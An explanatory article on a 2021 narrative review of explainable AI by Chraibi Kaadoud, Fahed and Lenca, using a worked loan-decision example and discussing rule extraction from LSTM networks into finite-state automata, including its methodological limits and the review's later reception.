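# The 2021 review of explainable AI by Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud, Lina Fahed and Philippe Lenca

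## What is the review, and what must a reader know to follow it?

*Explainable AI* is a 2021 narrative review by Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud, Lina Fahed and Philippe Lenca, who look at where research on explanation meets knowledge discovery, knowledge representation and representation learning. They conclude that researchers who want to make black-box models more transparent should draw more on past and recent work in two neighbouring fields, one dealing with knowledge and the other with representation learning. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to a given audience. A black-box model is one whose route from input to output people cannot readily follow, and deep neural networks are the standard example.

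The three authors start by observing that XAI has become very active, mainly because black-box models have spread. They set out to make visible the links they see between XAI and other fields, which researchers have mostly left implicit.

### Authors, venue and readers

In 2021 Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud was a postdoctoral researcher in XAI, Lina Fahed was an associate professor in computer science, and Philippe Lenca was a professor and head of the department of Logics in Uses, Social Science and Information Science. All three worked at IMT Atlantique, an engineering school in Brest, France, and belonged to the DECIDE (Decision Aid and Knowledge Discovery) team of the Lab-STICC laboratory. They were therefore in part recommending their own team's field, whose literature they knew as insiders and had a reason to think well of. Chraibi Kaadoud had also worked on neural networks, and her 2018 dissertation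 at Bordeaux dealt with extracting rules from recurrent ones. She holds a doctorate in AI and a double master's degree in computer engineering and cognitive science, according to IPIE's online profile, *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*.

The paper appeared at the twelfth workshop on Modelling and Reasoning in Context, on 19 and 20 August 2021. The workshop accompanied the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), nominally in Montreal but held online. The bibliographic record, dblp's *MRC@IJCAI 2021*, lists the paper on pages 28 to 40, as the last of four regular papers and before three short papers. The volume, *Proceedings of the Twelfth International Workshop Modelling and Reasoning in Context* (2021), was published on 31 October 2021 as number 2995 in the CEUR Workshop Proceedings series.

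A workshop is less formal than the main conference. In their call for papers, EasyChair's *MRC-HCCS 2021*, the organisers invited surveys alongside position papers, case studies and early work by students, so a literature review fitted well. They also complained that XAI researchers too often concentrated on the transparency of algorithms and neglected what makes an explanation work for a particular user.

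Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors present the paper as an introduction to XAI for multidisciplinary researchers, AI specialists and users who already know something about AI. A complete newcomer needs to learn some vocabulary first.

### What a narrative review can show

A systematic review follows a protocol, fixed in advance, that sets which databases to search, which terms to use and which works to keep. This lets other people repeat the search and makes the resulting counts meaningful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) is a systematic review that sorts the XAI literature into a hierarchy with four main clusters, including review articles, theories and notions, and methods. A narrative review has no such protocol, and its authors choose works by judgement and connect them in an argument.

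This freedom is useful for a review that looks for links between fields, because a search term finds only the works that use it. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched the Scopus database for XAI and related terms and found that interest had spread through the research community only from 2017. Yet *Automata-based Explainable Representation for a Complex System of Multivariate Times Series*, a 2022 follow-up paper by Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and colleagues, traces models that aim at explanation and transparency back to work by Shortliffe in 1974. A search for "XAI" could easily miss such work because it predates the term, but a reader who knows both literatures would think of it.

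Nobody can tell from a narrative review how many relevant works it left out, or whether those works would have supported a different conclusion. Such a review can show that a link between two fields exists by giving examples, but it cannot show how common the link is. Experiments are needed to show that researchers who follow the link will produce better explanations. *Explainable AI* concludes with a recommendation about what XAI researchers should do, which therefore needs support from outside the review.

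### One loan decision, written twice

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention a rejected loan application as a case where somebody wants the reason for one specific decision. A loan also serves well to explain the vocabulary. Suppose that a bank lends under this rule:

> If the applicant earns at least 30,000 euros a year and has missed no payment in the last twelve months, grant the loan. Otherwise refuse it.

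The rule is symbolic, meaning it is made of discrete units that people can read. An applicant can check it against a payslip and a bank statement.

Now suppose that the bank replaces the rule with a very small neural network. The network converts the applicant's data into three intermediate numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and combines them into a score:

score = σ(−2.0 h₁ + 1.5 h₂ − 0.5 h₃ + 0.8), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

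The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the bank lends when the score is above 0.5. The two procedures compare as follows for four applicants with invented figures.

| Applicant | Income (euros) | Missed payments | Decision under the rule | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Score | Decision under the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24,000 | 2 | refuse | (0.91, 0.07, 0.64) | 0.23 | refuse |
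| B | 26,000 | 1 | refuse | (0.88, 0.10, 0.60) | 0.25 | refuse |
| C | 41,000 | 0 | grant | (0.12, 0.85, 0.30) | 0.84 | grant |
| D | 31,000 | 0 | grant | (0.70, 0.40, 0.55) | 0.43 | refuse |

For applicant A, the sum inside the brackets is −1.82 + 0.105 − 0.32 + 0.8 = −1.235, which σ converts to 0.23. Every step can be inspected, but A still doesn't know what went wrong. The network is sub-symbolic, which means that what it has learned about lending is held in numerical weights and activations (the numbers its units produce) that have no direct interpretation.

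A patient person could still work something out from three intermediate numbers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that deep networks have hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, which makes them black boxes. They treat explainability as a problem that arose with sub-symbolic techniques and that the older expert systems and rule-based models did not have. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more sceptical of such divisions and questions the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Symbolic form makes reading possible but does not guarantee it, since no loan officer could follow a lending rule with four thousand conditions.

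Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and tested it so well that they trust its results. Other systems need explanation, they argue, because people have not fully specified the problem. For example, a bank may want its lending to be fair but be unable to write down everything it means by fairness. It can build in protection for certain groups and still overlook a bias that nobody anticipated. Since the bank cannot test for a criterion it has not fully stated, it needs reasons for each decision that a person can examine.

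### Knowledge discovery and knowledge representation

The review's "knowledge" side has two parts, and the bank's rule illustrates both. One is knowledge discovery, which means finding valid and useful patterns in data. A common type of pattern is the association rule, which has the form "where X occurs, Y tends to occur". Analysts judge a rule by its support, the share of all records that contain both X and Y, and its confidence, the share of records with X that also contain Y. If the bank's archive holds 1,000 old loans, 100 of the borrowers had missed a payment beforehand, and 40 of those 100 later defaulted, then the rule "missed payment → default" has a support of 4% and a confidence of 40%. If only 60 of the 1,000 borrowers (6%) defaulted overall, the rule looks worth acting on, although it does not prove that missed payments cause defaults.

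Knowledge representation means writing knowledge in a form that a machine can reason with. In logical notation the lending condition becomes:

Income(x) ≥ 30,000 ∧ Missed(x) = 0 → Grant(x)

Rules are one such form. An ontology defines the terms of a domain and how they relate (a mortgage is a kind of loan), and a knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things.

Once knowledge is in logical form, explanations take little extra work. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) describes how a formal proof can explain a positive result and a counter-model a negative one. The proof for applicant C is short. C earns 41,000 euros, which is at least 30,000, and has missed no payments, so the loan follows from the rule. There is no such proof for applicant A, but there is a counter-model, a possible state of affairs in which A earns 24,000 euros,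 has missed two payments and gets no loan, and the rule still holds. The bank refuses the loan because nothing it knows obliges it to lend.

The hard part is getting from a trained network to a formula like this one. The same work includes a doubt about using symbolic systems to interpret machine-learning models. They may not be accurate enough to support explanations, and if they were, people could use them instead of the models from the start. Researchers are still interested in the symbolic approach, and a 2025 review in the same format, *Narrative Review on Symbolic Approaches for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is devoted entirely to it.

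### Representation learning, hidden representations and latent space

A person chose income and missed payments for the bank's rule. In representation learning, the model instead learns its own useful features from raw data, such as two years of account transactions. Some of these features may not match any concept that a loan officer has a word for.

The features appear inside the network as hidden representations. A hidden representation is the pattern of numbers that a layer produces for an input. For applicant A, it is (0.91, 0.07, 0.64). The latent space is the multidimensional space in which a layer's hidden representations lie. In the example it has three dimensions, and each applicant is a point in it. Distances between points are informative, since A and B lie about 0.06 apart and receive nearly the same score, while A and C lie about 1.16 apart and receive opposite decisions. The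 axes have no labels, however, so the first might track something like financial strain or a mixture of five things, and we cannot tell which from the numbers alone.

Chraibi Kaadoud (2022) defines both terms similarly in *Modeling Implicit Learning*, a set of slides for a seminar at Télécom Paris. She describes a hidden representation as machine-readable and dependent on the layer that encodes it, and a latent space as meaningful but "not directly interpretable". Each layer has its own latent space. She places these definitions beside a figure from the 2021 review that shows where low-level and high-level representations lie in a deep network. In their 2022 follow-up paper, she and her colleagues also refer readers to the review for definitions of these concepts. Her own method for extracting rules from a network begins by grouping nearby points in latent space.

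### Interpretability and explainability

Researchers have often used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes. Chraibi Kaadoud separates them in her seminar slides of March 2022. She defines interpretability as the "capacity of breaking down all the inner mechanisms of the black box", and adds in brackets that one need not understand them. By this definition, the arithmetic for applicant A already counts as interpretation. Explainability concerns an audience, for whom an explainable AI "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

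Chraibi Kaadoud presents both definitions as quotations, but only the second appears word for word in its source, the overview by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. She credits the first to Doshi-Velez and Kim, but the phrase does not occur in their paper. They define interpretability as being able to explain something, or present it, "in understandable terms to a human". The difference matters because human understanding is central to their definition, and hers explicitly does not require it. Leite and Schoenauer, in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides from April 2021, cite the same paper and keep the requirement that the description of a system's internals be understandable to humans. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define interpretability in terms of a human observer, as the degree to which a model makes sense to that person. They treat it as a passive characteristic,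 and explainability as an active one that covers whatever a model does to clarify its workings. The definition of interpretability in the March slides is best read as Chraibi Kaadoud's own.

She had dropped it by July 2022. In *XR-CSB*, French slides for a conference in Saint-Étienne, Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and colleagues (2022) cite a 2018 overview by Gilpin and others instead. There, interpretability means describing a system's internal mechanisms to people with technical knowledge, to show how the model behaves when its inputs or parameters change. Explainability means giving a chosen audience information that is complete in itself and suited to its questions and to what it already knows. They summarise interpretability as oriented towards data and models, and explainability as oriented towards audience and context. They add that both depend on the expert's cognition, knowledge and prejudices.

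At the bank, a data scientist who varies A's income and watches how the score changes is doing interpretability work in this later sense. Explainability begins when someone has to tell A why the bank refused the loan, and A, the loan officer and a government inspector would each need a different explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ask that an explanation be both comprehensible and an accurate proxy for the decision maker, which here is the network. If the bank kept quoting its old rule to explain the network's refusals, A and B would hear a plausible reason, but the rule could not explain the refusal of D, who earns 31,000 euros, has missed no payments and meets all its conditions.

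## How does the review connect explanation with knowledge and learned representations?

*Explainable AI* proceeds by comparison. Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca survey research on knowledge and research on representation learning, and discuss where each resembles or meets XAI. What follows draws on the paper's abstract, one of its figures and its authors' later references to it, and not on its full text. The argument has four steps:

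1. XAI has objectives, which earlier researchers defined, and specific methods for reaching them.
2. Research on knowledge and on representation learning resembles XAI and meets it at certain points.
3. These links exist, but they are implicit.
4. XAI researchers should therefore take more from both domains.

Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca take the objectives of XAI from existing literature. In 2022, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues cited the review for the idea that an explanation serves as an interface between a system and a target audience. A technique borrowed from another field must therefore produce something that is true of the system and useful to the audience.

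The claim that the links are implicit is only partly right. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), which appeared over a year before the workshop, covers several projects that connect the fields explicitly. One is an ontology design pattern for explanations, a reusable template based on what explanations depend on, where people use them and which goals they serve. Another is Dedalo, a system by Tiddi and others that uses background knowledge to explain groups of data points. The claim holds better for the research communities as a whole. Knowledge representation and machine learning developed largely apart for about four decades, so a specialist in one could easily miss a useful result in the other.

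The recommendation needs more support than the other steps. If two fields have overlapping aims, researchers in one have a reason to look at the other's tools, but those tools may still fail when used to study something different. Specific cases make this easier to judge, and the bank's loan network can provide one for each point where the fields overlap.

### A mined rule as an explanation

Suppose that the bank runs its network on 1,000 past applications, records each decision with the applicant's data, and searches the table for association rules. The network refuses 300 of the applicants, including 180 of the 200 who earn less than 32,000 euros. The rule "income below 32,000 → the network refuses" has a support of 18% and a confidence of 90%, compared with an overall refusal rate of 30%. Applicant D, who earns 31,000 euros and met every condition of the old lending rule, now has a possible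 reason for the refusal.

This reason is incomplete. Twenty people below the threshold did get loans, and D may fairly ask what they had that D lacks. The rule also leaves 120 of the 300 refusals unexplained. More seriously, support and confidence only measure how often things occur together. Perhaps the low earners in the archive also changed jobs more often, and the network reacts to that. The bank can check by changing only D's income in the input, to 41,000 euros, and running the network again. If the network still refuses the loan, low income was not the deciding factor.

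Knowledge discovery does not normally need this test because it is usually about the world that the data describe. The rule "missed payment → default" from the bank's archive is about borrowers. It would stay true even if the network ignored missed payments, but a bank that cited it to a refused applicant would then be giving a false account of the decision. The same mining algorithm can help explain the network's decisions, but researchers have to apply it to those decisions instead of the borrowers' outcomes, and then check the rules by intervening on the inputs.

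XAI researchers who present rules to users still have a good practical reason to borrow from rule mining, because both fields can produce far more rules than anyone can read. For each yes-or-no attribute, a rule's condition can require a yes, require a no or leave the attribute out. With only 20 attributes, that gives 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion, possible conditions. People who mine rules have dealt with this problem for years and have developed ways to discard redundant or uninteresting rules, which XAI researchers could use instead of developing their own.

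### An ontology as the vocabulary

Mined rules use the database's column names. Suppose the bank finds three such rules, which show that the network tends to refuse people who have missed a card repayment, missed a rent payment or left a phone bill unpaid. An ontology of personal finance classes all three as kinds of payment arrears. Software can use this classification to merge the rules into one, "payment arrears → the network refuses", and to choose the level of detail for each reader. For example, it can show an inspector the general rule and tell the applicant about the unpaid phone bill.

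The merged rule is easier to understand but may be less accurate. If the ontology also classes unpaid tax as arrears, the rule now covers tax debts, even though the network may never have reacted to them. The ontology defines arrears correctly but contains no information about how this network treats them. Somebody has to test how the network responds to each kind of arrears before merging.

Dedalo instead starts with clusters and looks for a description of them in Linked Data, public datasets whose facts refer to one another. According to *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, it combines inductive logic programming with a heuristic search. Inductive logic programming looks for logical conditions that cover a given set of examples and exclude others. Given a cluster of refused applicants with no obvious common feature, such a system might find that most of them live in towns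 where a large employer has closed. The bank's table has no column for that, so rule mining on the table could not have found it. The network didn't have that column either, so it must have reacted to something that goes with it, such as irregular pay. The description would therefore give an analyst a good lead, but it would not be a suitable reason to give in a refusal letter.

Knowledge representation also offers ways of reasoning, such as abduction, in which a program starts from an observation and searches for facts that would explain it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* bases part of its case for symbolic explanation on abduction. Under the bank's old rule, abduction from the refusal of applicant A yields two sufficient reasons, an income below 30,000 euros and a missed payment in the last year. A needs to know both, because someone who hears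 only about the income might find a better-paid job, apply again within the year and be refused for the missed payment.

Abduction needs written rules, so the bank would first have to produce rules that imitate the network. An explanation can be accurate for only some cases, which weakens the earlier objection that such rules will be either too inaccurate to explain the model or accurate enough to replace it. The mined rule about incomes below 32,000 euros doesn't cover the other 800 applicants, so it could never replace the network, but it may still serve D well enough if it passes the test on D's income. The bank would have to be open about where the rule applies.

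### Features that become more abstract with depth

The review connects explanation with representation learning through what happens between a network's input and its output. It includes a schematic of a deep network that marks the positions of a low-level and a high-level representation among the hidden layers. Chraibi Kaadoud reproduced this figure in her 2022 seminar slides under the heading of hierarchical representations.

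A larger loan network, with several hidden layers and an applicant's last 24 month-end balances as input, can illustrate the hierarchy. A unit in an early layer might respond when the balance of one particular month is below zero. A unit in the next layer could combine several of these and respond to three overdrawn months in a row. A unit in a deeper layer might respond to what a loan officer might call "temporary trouble", a run of overdrawn months followed by a steady recovery, whether the trouble came in March or in October. This unit is more abstract in the sense that it no longer depends on any single balance.

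Every unit in the example has a meaning that fits into a sentence, but real units often respond to mixtures of features. The term "high-level" can also mislead, because researchers use it in two ways. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, describe interpretable representations as translating the low-level data representation that a model needs for good predictions into high-level concepts that people understand. In this sense, high-level concepts are intelligible by definition. In a diagram of a network's layers, a high-level representation is a deep one, and people may not be able to understand it, because training favors features that improve the prediction, whether or not they are intelligible.

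Some translation is therefore necessary, and it can draw on both human knowledge and the network's activations. Loan officers could label 200 applicants according to whether they had been in temporary trouble, and a researcher could train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations of one layer. If the classifier succeeds on applicants outside its training data, the layer holds information about the concept, but the network may not use that information in its decisions. To find out, the researcher would have to alter the activations in the direction the classifier identified and check whether the loan score changes.

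This is probably the strongest argument for the review's advice to borrow from both domains, although a survey of similarities cannot replace experiments like these.

### Symbolic and sub-symbolic techniques as complements

Calegari, Ciatto and Omicini (2020) had already taken a related position in *On the Integration of Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Techniques for XAI*. They treat the two kinds of technique as complementary and focus on how to combine them in working systems. Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca make a looser proposal, in which they recommend literatures to a research community. An XAI researcher could follow it by reading about rule mining and adopting a way to shorten lists of rules, without building a combined system.

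The review's conclusion about complementarity has wide support, but it doesn't specify how to design a hybrid system. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* describes knowledge representation as a widely accepted asset for such systems but finds no consensus on how to achieve explainability. Candidate methods include inductive logic programming and Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical formulas so that a formula can have exceptions.

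Whether a technique is symbolic also depends on which part of it one looks at. One way to classify explanation methods is by the format of their output, which may be numbers, rules, text, images or a mixture. This puts the bank's original lending rule and the rule mined from the network in the same class. But the original rule was the decision procedure itself, while the mined rule is an after-the-fact approximation of a procedure that remains sub-symbolic. The two rules fall on different sides of a distinction that Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues make in their 2022 paper, between models that are transparent by design and models that need external, post-hoc methods to explain them.

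Both classifications are useful to different people. Whether applicant D can follow the explanation depends largely on its format. An inspector checking whether the bank treats applicants lawfully cares more about whether the rule is the procedure itself or an approximation of it, and how often any approximation is wrong. A method from the knowledge side can fall into either category, so its origin alone doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true of the model.

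The literature has not settled on one scheme since. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed work on symbolic explanation of deep networks from January 2017 to June 2025. They found three approaches mixed together without a unifying view: extracting symbolic knowledge from trained networks, injecting knowledge into them, and building systems that are hybrid from the start.

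## How can readable rules be extracted from a neural network?

*Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2021) describes a method that turns a network's hidden representations into a finite-state automaton, a graph of states and labelled transitions that accepts some sequences of symbols and rejects others. The method is a small example of the link between learned representations and readable knowledge that the 2021 review recommends.

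The research began during Chraibi Kaadoud's doctorate at Inria Bordeaux, a centre of the French national institute for computer science. Algo'Tech, a company that makes software for drawing electrical diagrams, financed the thesis. In *Apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents* (2018), she describes how experts at first follow the rules of their trade deliberately but, after enough repetition, make choices without thinking about them. They then find it hard to explain their choices or teach them to others. A network trained on the experts' work might learn these unstated rules, and a company that could extract them from the network would have them in writing.

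### Sequences with known rules

To find out whether extracted rules are right, researchers need sequences whose rules they already know. Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors used the Reber grammar, which the psychologist Arthur Reber introduced in 1967 for experiments on how people learn rules without being aware of them. Every sequence starts with B and ends with E. In between, it moves through a graph of six nodes:

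| Current node | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|
| 0 (after B) | T (go to 1) or P (go to 2) |
| 1 | S (stay at 1) or X (go to 3) |
| 2 | T (stay at 2) or V (go to 4) |
| 3 | X (go to 2) or S (go to 5) |
| 4 | P (go to 3) or V (go to 5) |
| 5 | E (end) |

BTXSE is valid because it passes through nodes 0, 1, 3 and 5. BTPPPPPE is invalid because its T leads to node 1, where only S or X can follow. The last symbol alone is not enough to predict the next one, because a T can lead either to node 1, where S or X follows, or to node 2, where T or V follows. A network that predicts well must therefore keep track of something like the current node.

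The Reber grammar also has two harder variants. The embedded Reber grammar places a Reber sequence between two matching symbols, so a sequence that begins with BT must end with TE, and one that begins with BP must end with PE. The network has to remember the second symbol almost to the end. The continuous variant joins such sequences into one long stream.

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent neural network with memory cells for processing sequences. It reads one symbol at a time and estimates the probability of each possible next symbol. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues trained it on 200,000 valid sequences from the Reber grammar, averaging about 8 symbols, and 200,000 from the embedded grammar, averaging about 12. They tested it on ten sets of 20,000 valid and 130,000 invalid sequences. It accepted over 99% of the valid sequences and rejected over 99% of the invalid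 ones. On the continuous grammar, it predicted a million symbols in a row without an error, but the researchers did not extract automata for that grammar.

The invalid sequences were an easy test. In her 2022 seminar slides, Chraibi Kaadoud describes them as random strings of the grammar's symbols. Nodes 0 to 4 each allow only two of the seven symbols, so most random strings break a rule within the first few steps. Valid sequences with a single wrong symbol would have been harder to reject.

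### From hidden patterns to an automaton

Other researchers had already extracted automata from simpler recurrent networks, but had little success with LSTMs. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Qinglong Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of recurrent network on the Tomita grammars, seven small sets of rules for sequences made from two symbols. Second-order networks, which multiply the input with the previous state, gave the best and most stable results overall. The researchers were surprised that LSTMs failed. They suspected that an LSTM keeps part of its state in its gates, the units that control what each memory cell takes in, keeps and passes on, so a record of the recurrent layer alone would be incomplete.

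Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors responded by recording only what each memory cell outputs. They argue that this output results from everything that happens inside the cell and its gates, so it should carry enough information. Their network has eight memory cells, so each step yields a pattern of eight numbers. For BTXSE they record four patterns, labelled B0, T1, X2 and S3 after the symbol and its time step.

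They then group the patterns with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. The researcher chooses k. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and each step from one pattern to the next becomes a transition. Chraibi Kaadoud illustrates this with five symbols, a, b, c, d and e, whose patterns fall into clusters 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0:

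| Time step | Symbol | Cluster | Transition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | start → 0 | a0 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 → 1 | b1 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 1 → 2 | c2 |
| 3 | d | 2 | 2 → 2 | d3 |
| 4 | e | 0 | 2 → 0 | e4 |

The patterns for c and d lie in the same cluster, so d produces a loop. The pattern for e lies in cluster 0 again, so the algorithm draws an arrow back to the existing state. If another b followed and its pattern fell into cluster 1, the arrow from 0 to 1 would get a second label, b5, and its count would rise to two. The time step in each label shows when the network made that transition. Removing the time steps leaves plain symbols, which are easier to compare with a grammar.

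The network processed abcde once, but because of the loop the automaton also accepts abcdde, abcddde and so on. This generalisation is correct only if the network treats repeated d's alike, and clustering alone can't show whether it does.

Two clean-up steps follow. If a symbol can lead from one state to several, a standard conversion produces an equivalent automaton in which each state has only one possible move per symbol. Minimisation then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations. The algorithm first marks every pair of states in which only one can end a sequence. It then marks every pair from which some symbol leads to a marked pair, repeats this until no new pairs are marked, and merges the states in each unmarked pair.

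### The choice of k

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues ran the extraction on 5,000 patterns, equivalent to about 700 Reber sequences, with values of k from 6 to 500. They repeated this ten times with different patterns. For each k, they fed valid sequences to the minimised automaton and counted how many it accepted.

They also calculated the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, the coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b). A point with a = 0.1 and b = 0.8 scores 0.875, and the maximum is 1.

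| Grammar | k | Valid sequences accepted | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber | above 50 | 70–100% | above 0.80 |
| Reber | above 100 | 85–100% | above 0.875 |
| Embedded Reber | above 50 | 85–100% | above 0.75 |
| Embedded Reber | above 100 | 87–100% | above 0.825 |

In their discussion, they say acceptance is above 80% for both grammars once k exceeds 50, but their results for the Reber grammar are as low as 70%. The silhouette coefficient peaked near k = 400, where the computation took days or even weeks, compared with minutes at k = 50.

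Setting k to the number of nodes in the grammar, a natural choice, produced invalid automata and the lowest acceptance. This meant six clusters for the Reber grammar and 14 for the embedded one. The hidden patterns probably depend on more than the current node, for example on the symbol that led there, so a small number of clusters mixes patterns from different nodes. Minimisation can't separate them later because it only merges duplicate states. The low acceptance is still surprising, because merging states only adds paths to an automaton, so a coarser one should accept more sequences, both valid and invalid. The paper doesn't explain the opposite result.

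A high acceptance rate for valid sequences is weak evidence by itself, because an automaton with a single state that loops on every symbol would accept every sequence, valid or not. Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors explain that they could not test their automata on invalid sequences, as other researchers do, because they had trained the network only on valid ones. That is a good reason when nobody knows the grammar, but for the Reber grammars they already had the invalid sequences they had used to test the network.

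Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) chose k differently in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*. They used a clear criterion, extracting five automata of increasing size from each network and keeping the one that performed best on a separate set of valid and invalid strings.

### Electrical diagrams and a learning agent

Electrical diagrams are a plausible place to look for unstated rules. *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams* reports that companies have no common standard for designing them, so each relies on its own experience. Chraibi Kaadoud studied three real diagrams of 30, 31 and 86 pages and drew up an electrical grammar by hand, with 15 nodes and 25 edges. Algo'Tech's experts validated the grammar.

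An LSTM then learned from 200,000 sequences of electrical components and was over 99% accurate in a test on 20,000 more. With k = 41, the extraction produced an automaton with 40 states and 25 symbols, one for each kind of component. The experts found in it much of what they knew about connecting components. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues conclude that a single page could summarise a diagram of several hundred pages.

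The published accounts differ on where the sequences came from. In a preprint with the same title, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) write that they generated them from a grammar that experts had designed and validated. In the journal version, they call the underlying grammar unknown and write that they followed the wiring in the three diagrams, then produced further sequences by using components that the experts considered equivalent. If the preprint is right, the network recovered rules that people had already written down, and the experts' approval is less impressive. The automaton is based on very little data, 79 time steps in the preprint and 93 in the journal. With 41 clusters, that is about two patterns per cluster, so the graph is close to a record of a few sequences. The researchers call the results preliminary and the experts' evaluation subjective.

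Chraibi Kaadoud later applied the approach to an agent that was still learning. In *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* (2022; IKE stands for Implicit Knowledge Extraction), she and her co-authors studied the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each move will bring. The researchers encoded its sequences of moves in a recurrent network and extracted automata for different stages of its training. They place the agent's "Aha! moment" at the point where this representation stabilises and the agent no longer learns. Because the method uses only the agent's moves, the automata describe its behaviour but not the reward estimates behind it.

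### What the automaton explains

A reader can follow a sequence through the automaton to see which earlier symbols led to a prediction, but only if its transitions occurred in the recorded inputs. In one demonstration, the researchers extracted an automaton from 15 patterns that came from the sequences BPVVE and BTXSE. The network had learned loops for a repeated S and a repeated T, but the automaton has neither loop because the two sequences don't contain those repetitions.

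Chraibi Kaadoud and her co-authors acknowledge this and treat it as useful, since researchers can examine one set of inputs and compare it with another. That is reasonable for explaining predictions the network has already made, but anticipating what it will do with new inputs requires wider coverage. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extracted transducers (automata that also produce output) from networks trained on real language data. They ran additional artificial strings through each network to reveal more transitions. Without these strings, accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points on the word-inflection and pronunciation data they checked.

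The dependence on k, the number of clusters, is harder to defend, because two people who choose different values can get different rules from the same network, even though the network works in only one way. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues describe k as a setting to adjust, since more clusters give more accuracy but less generality and take more computing time. In the preprint they add that relevance to the question matters more than accuracy. *DeepDFA* (2024) includes the related criticism that the automaton depends on how well the clustering algorithm performs. It proposes training a network that is itself equivalent to an automaton, so that the two cannot differ. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a procedure without k, which merges two states only when the network's internal activations have become the same.

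Clustering compares well with one major alternative, which builds an automaton by querying the network as a black box. For a Tomita grammar that needs only four states, Dave and colleagues found that the query method sometimes produced automata with more than 200 states, while clustering mostly produced fewer than ten. Clustering also gave more consistent results with some types of network than with others. On languages of nested brackets, the accuracy of automata extracted by clustering from LSTMs and similar networks often had a standard deviation of 7 to 17 percentage points across random starting weights, compared with 0.5 to 3 points for second-order networks.

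LSTMs also pose a problem that no choice of k can solve. Ginn and colleagues avoided them because their memory cells retain information about earlier states, whereas the next state of an automaton depends only on the current state and the next symbol. The equation for a cell's output shows how information can escape the recorded patterns:

output = h(memory) × output gate

Suppose that h(memory) is 0.9 when the sequence began with BT and −0.9 when it began with BP. If the output gate is at 0.01, the recorded outputs are 0.009 and −0.009, and k-means will probably put them in the same cluster. The memory cell still stores the difference, and the output gate can open later, but the automaton no longer distinguishes the two beginnings. It would then accept both the valid sequence BTBPVVETE and BTBPVVEPE, which has the wrong ending. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues take the automaton's acceptance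 of complete valid sequences as a sign that it respects such long-term dependencies. Their test cannot show this, because they never check whether the automaton rejects a wrong ending. They propose studying the activity of gates and memory cells as a next step.

An automaton can also match a network's behaviour without showing how the network computes it. The graph may show that S leads from one state to another, but not how the network's 424 weights produce this transition. The test with valid sequences compares the automaton with the grammar, so a more direct test is needed to check that it matches the network. An accurate description of the network would also have to reproduce its mistakes, so researchers should compare the automaton and the network on sequences that the network gets wrong.

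An extracted automaton may also be too large to read. Ginn and colleagues extracted a transducer with 280 states for inflecting words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Human experts had built one with 30 states and the same accuracy.

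## How was the review received, and what has later work found?

The best-documented uses of the 2021 review are by its authors. Chraibi Kaadoud used it in a 2022 seminar at Télécom Paris. A paper on time series that Chraibi Kaadoud published later that year with Fahed, Lenca and other colleagues cites the review twice, both times for its account of concepts and not for its recommendation.

Self-citations show what the authors found useful in their own work, but not how far the review reached other people. Bollaert and Coppin (2024), from the same laboratory, Lab-STICC at IMT Atlantique, do not cite the review in *Vers l'XAI sémantique*, although they trace the development of XAI through more than a hundred references. One missing citation is weak evidence of limited reach, but Bollaert and Coppin draw heavily on psychology and philosophy, so two teams in one laboratory seem to have approached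 the same subject through largely different literatures. This looks like a local example of what Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca had complained about in the review, that nobody makes the links between fields explicit.

### A field with many reviews

A new review of XAI competes with many others. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an article for the French data-protection authority, analysed over 16,000 publications from Semantic Scholar. They found that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of publications on XAI as on comparable topics in computer science. The article does not name the comparison topics, so this figure is hard to check.

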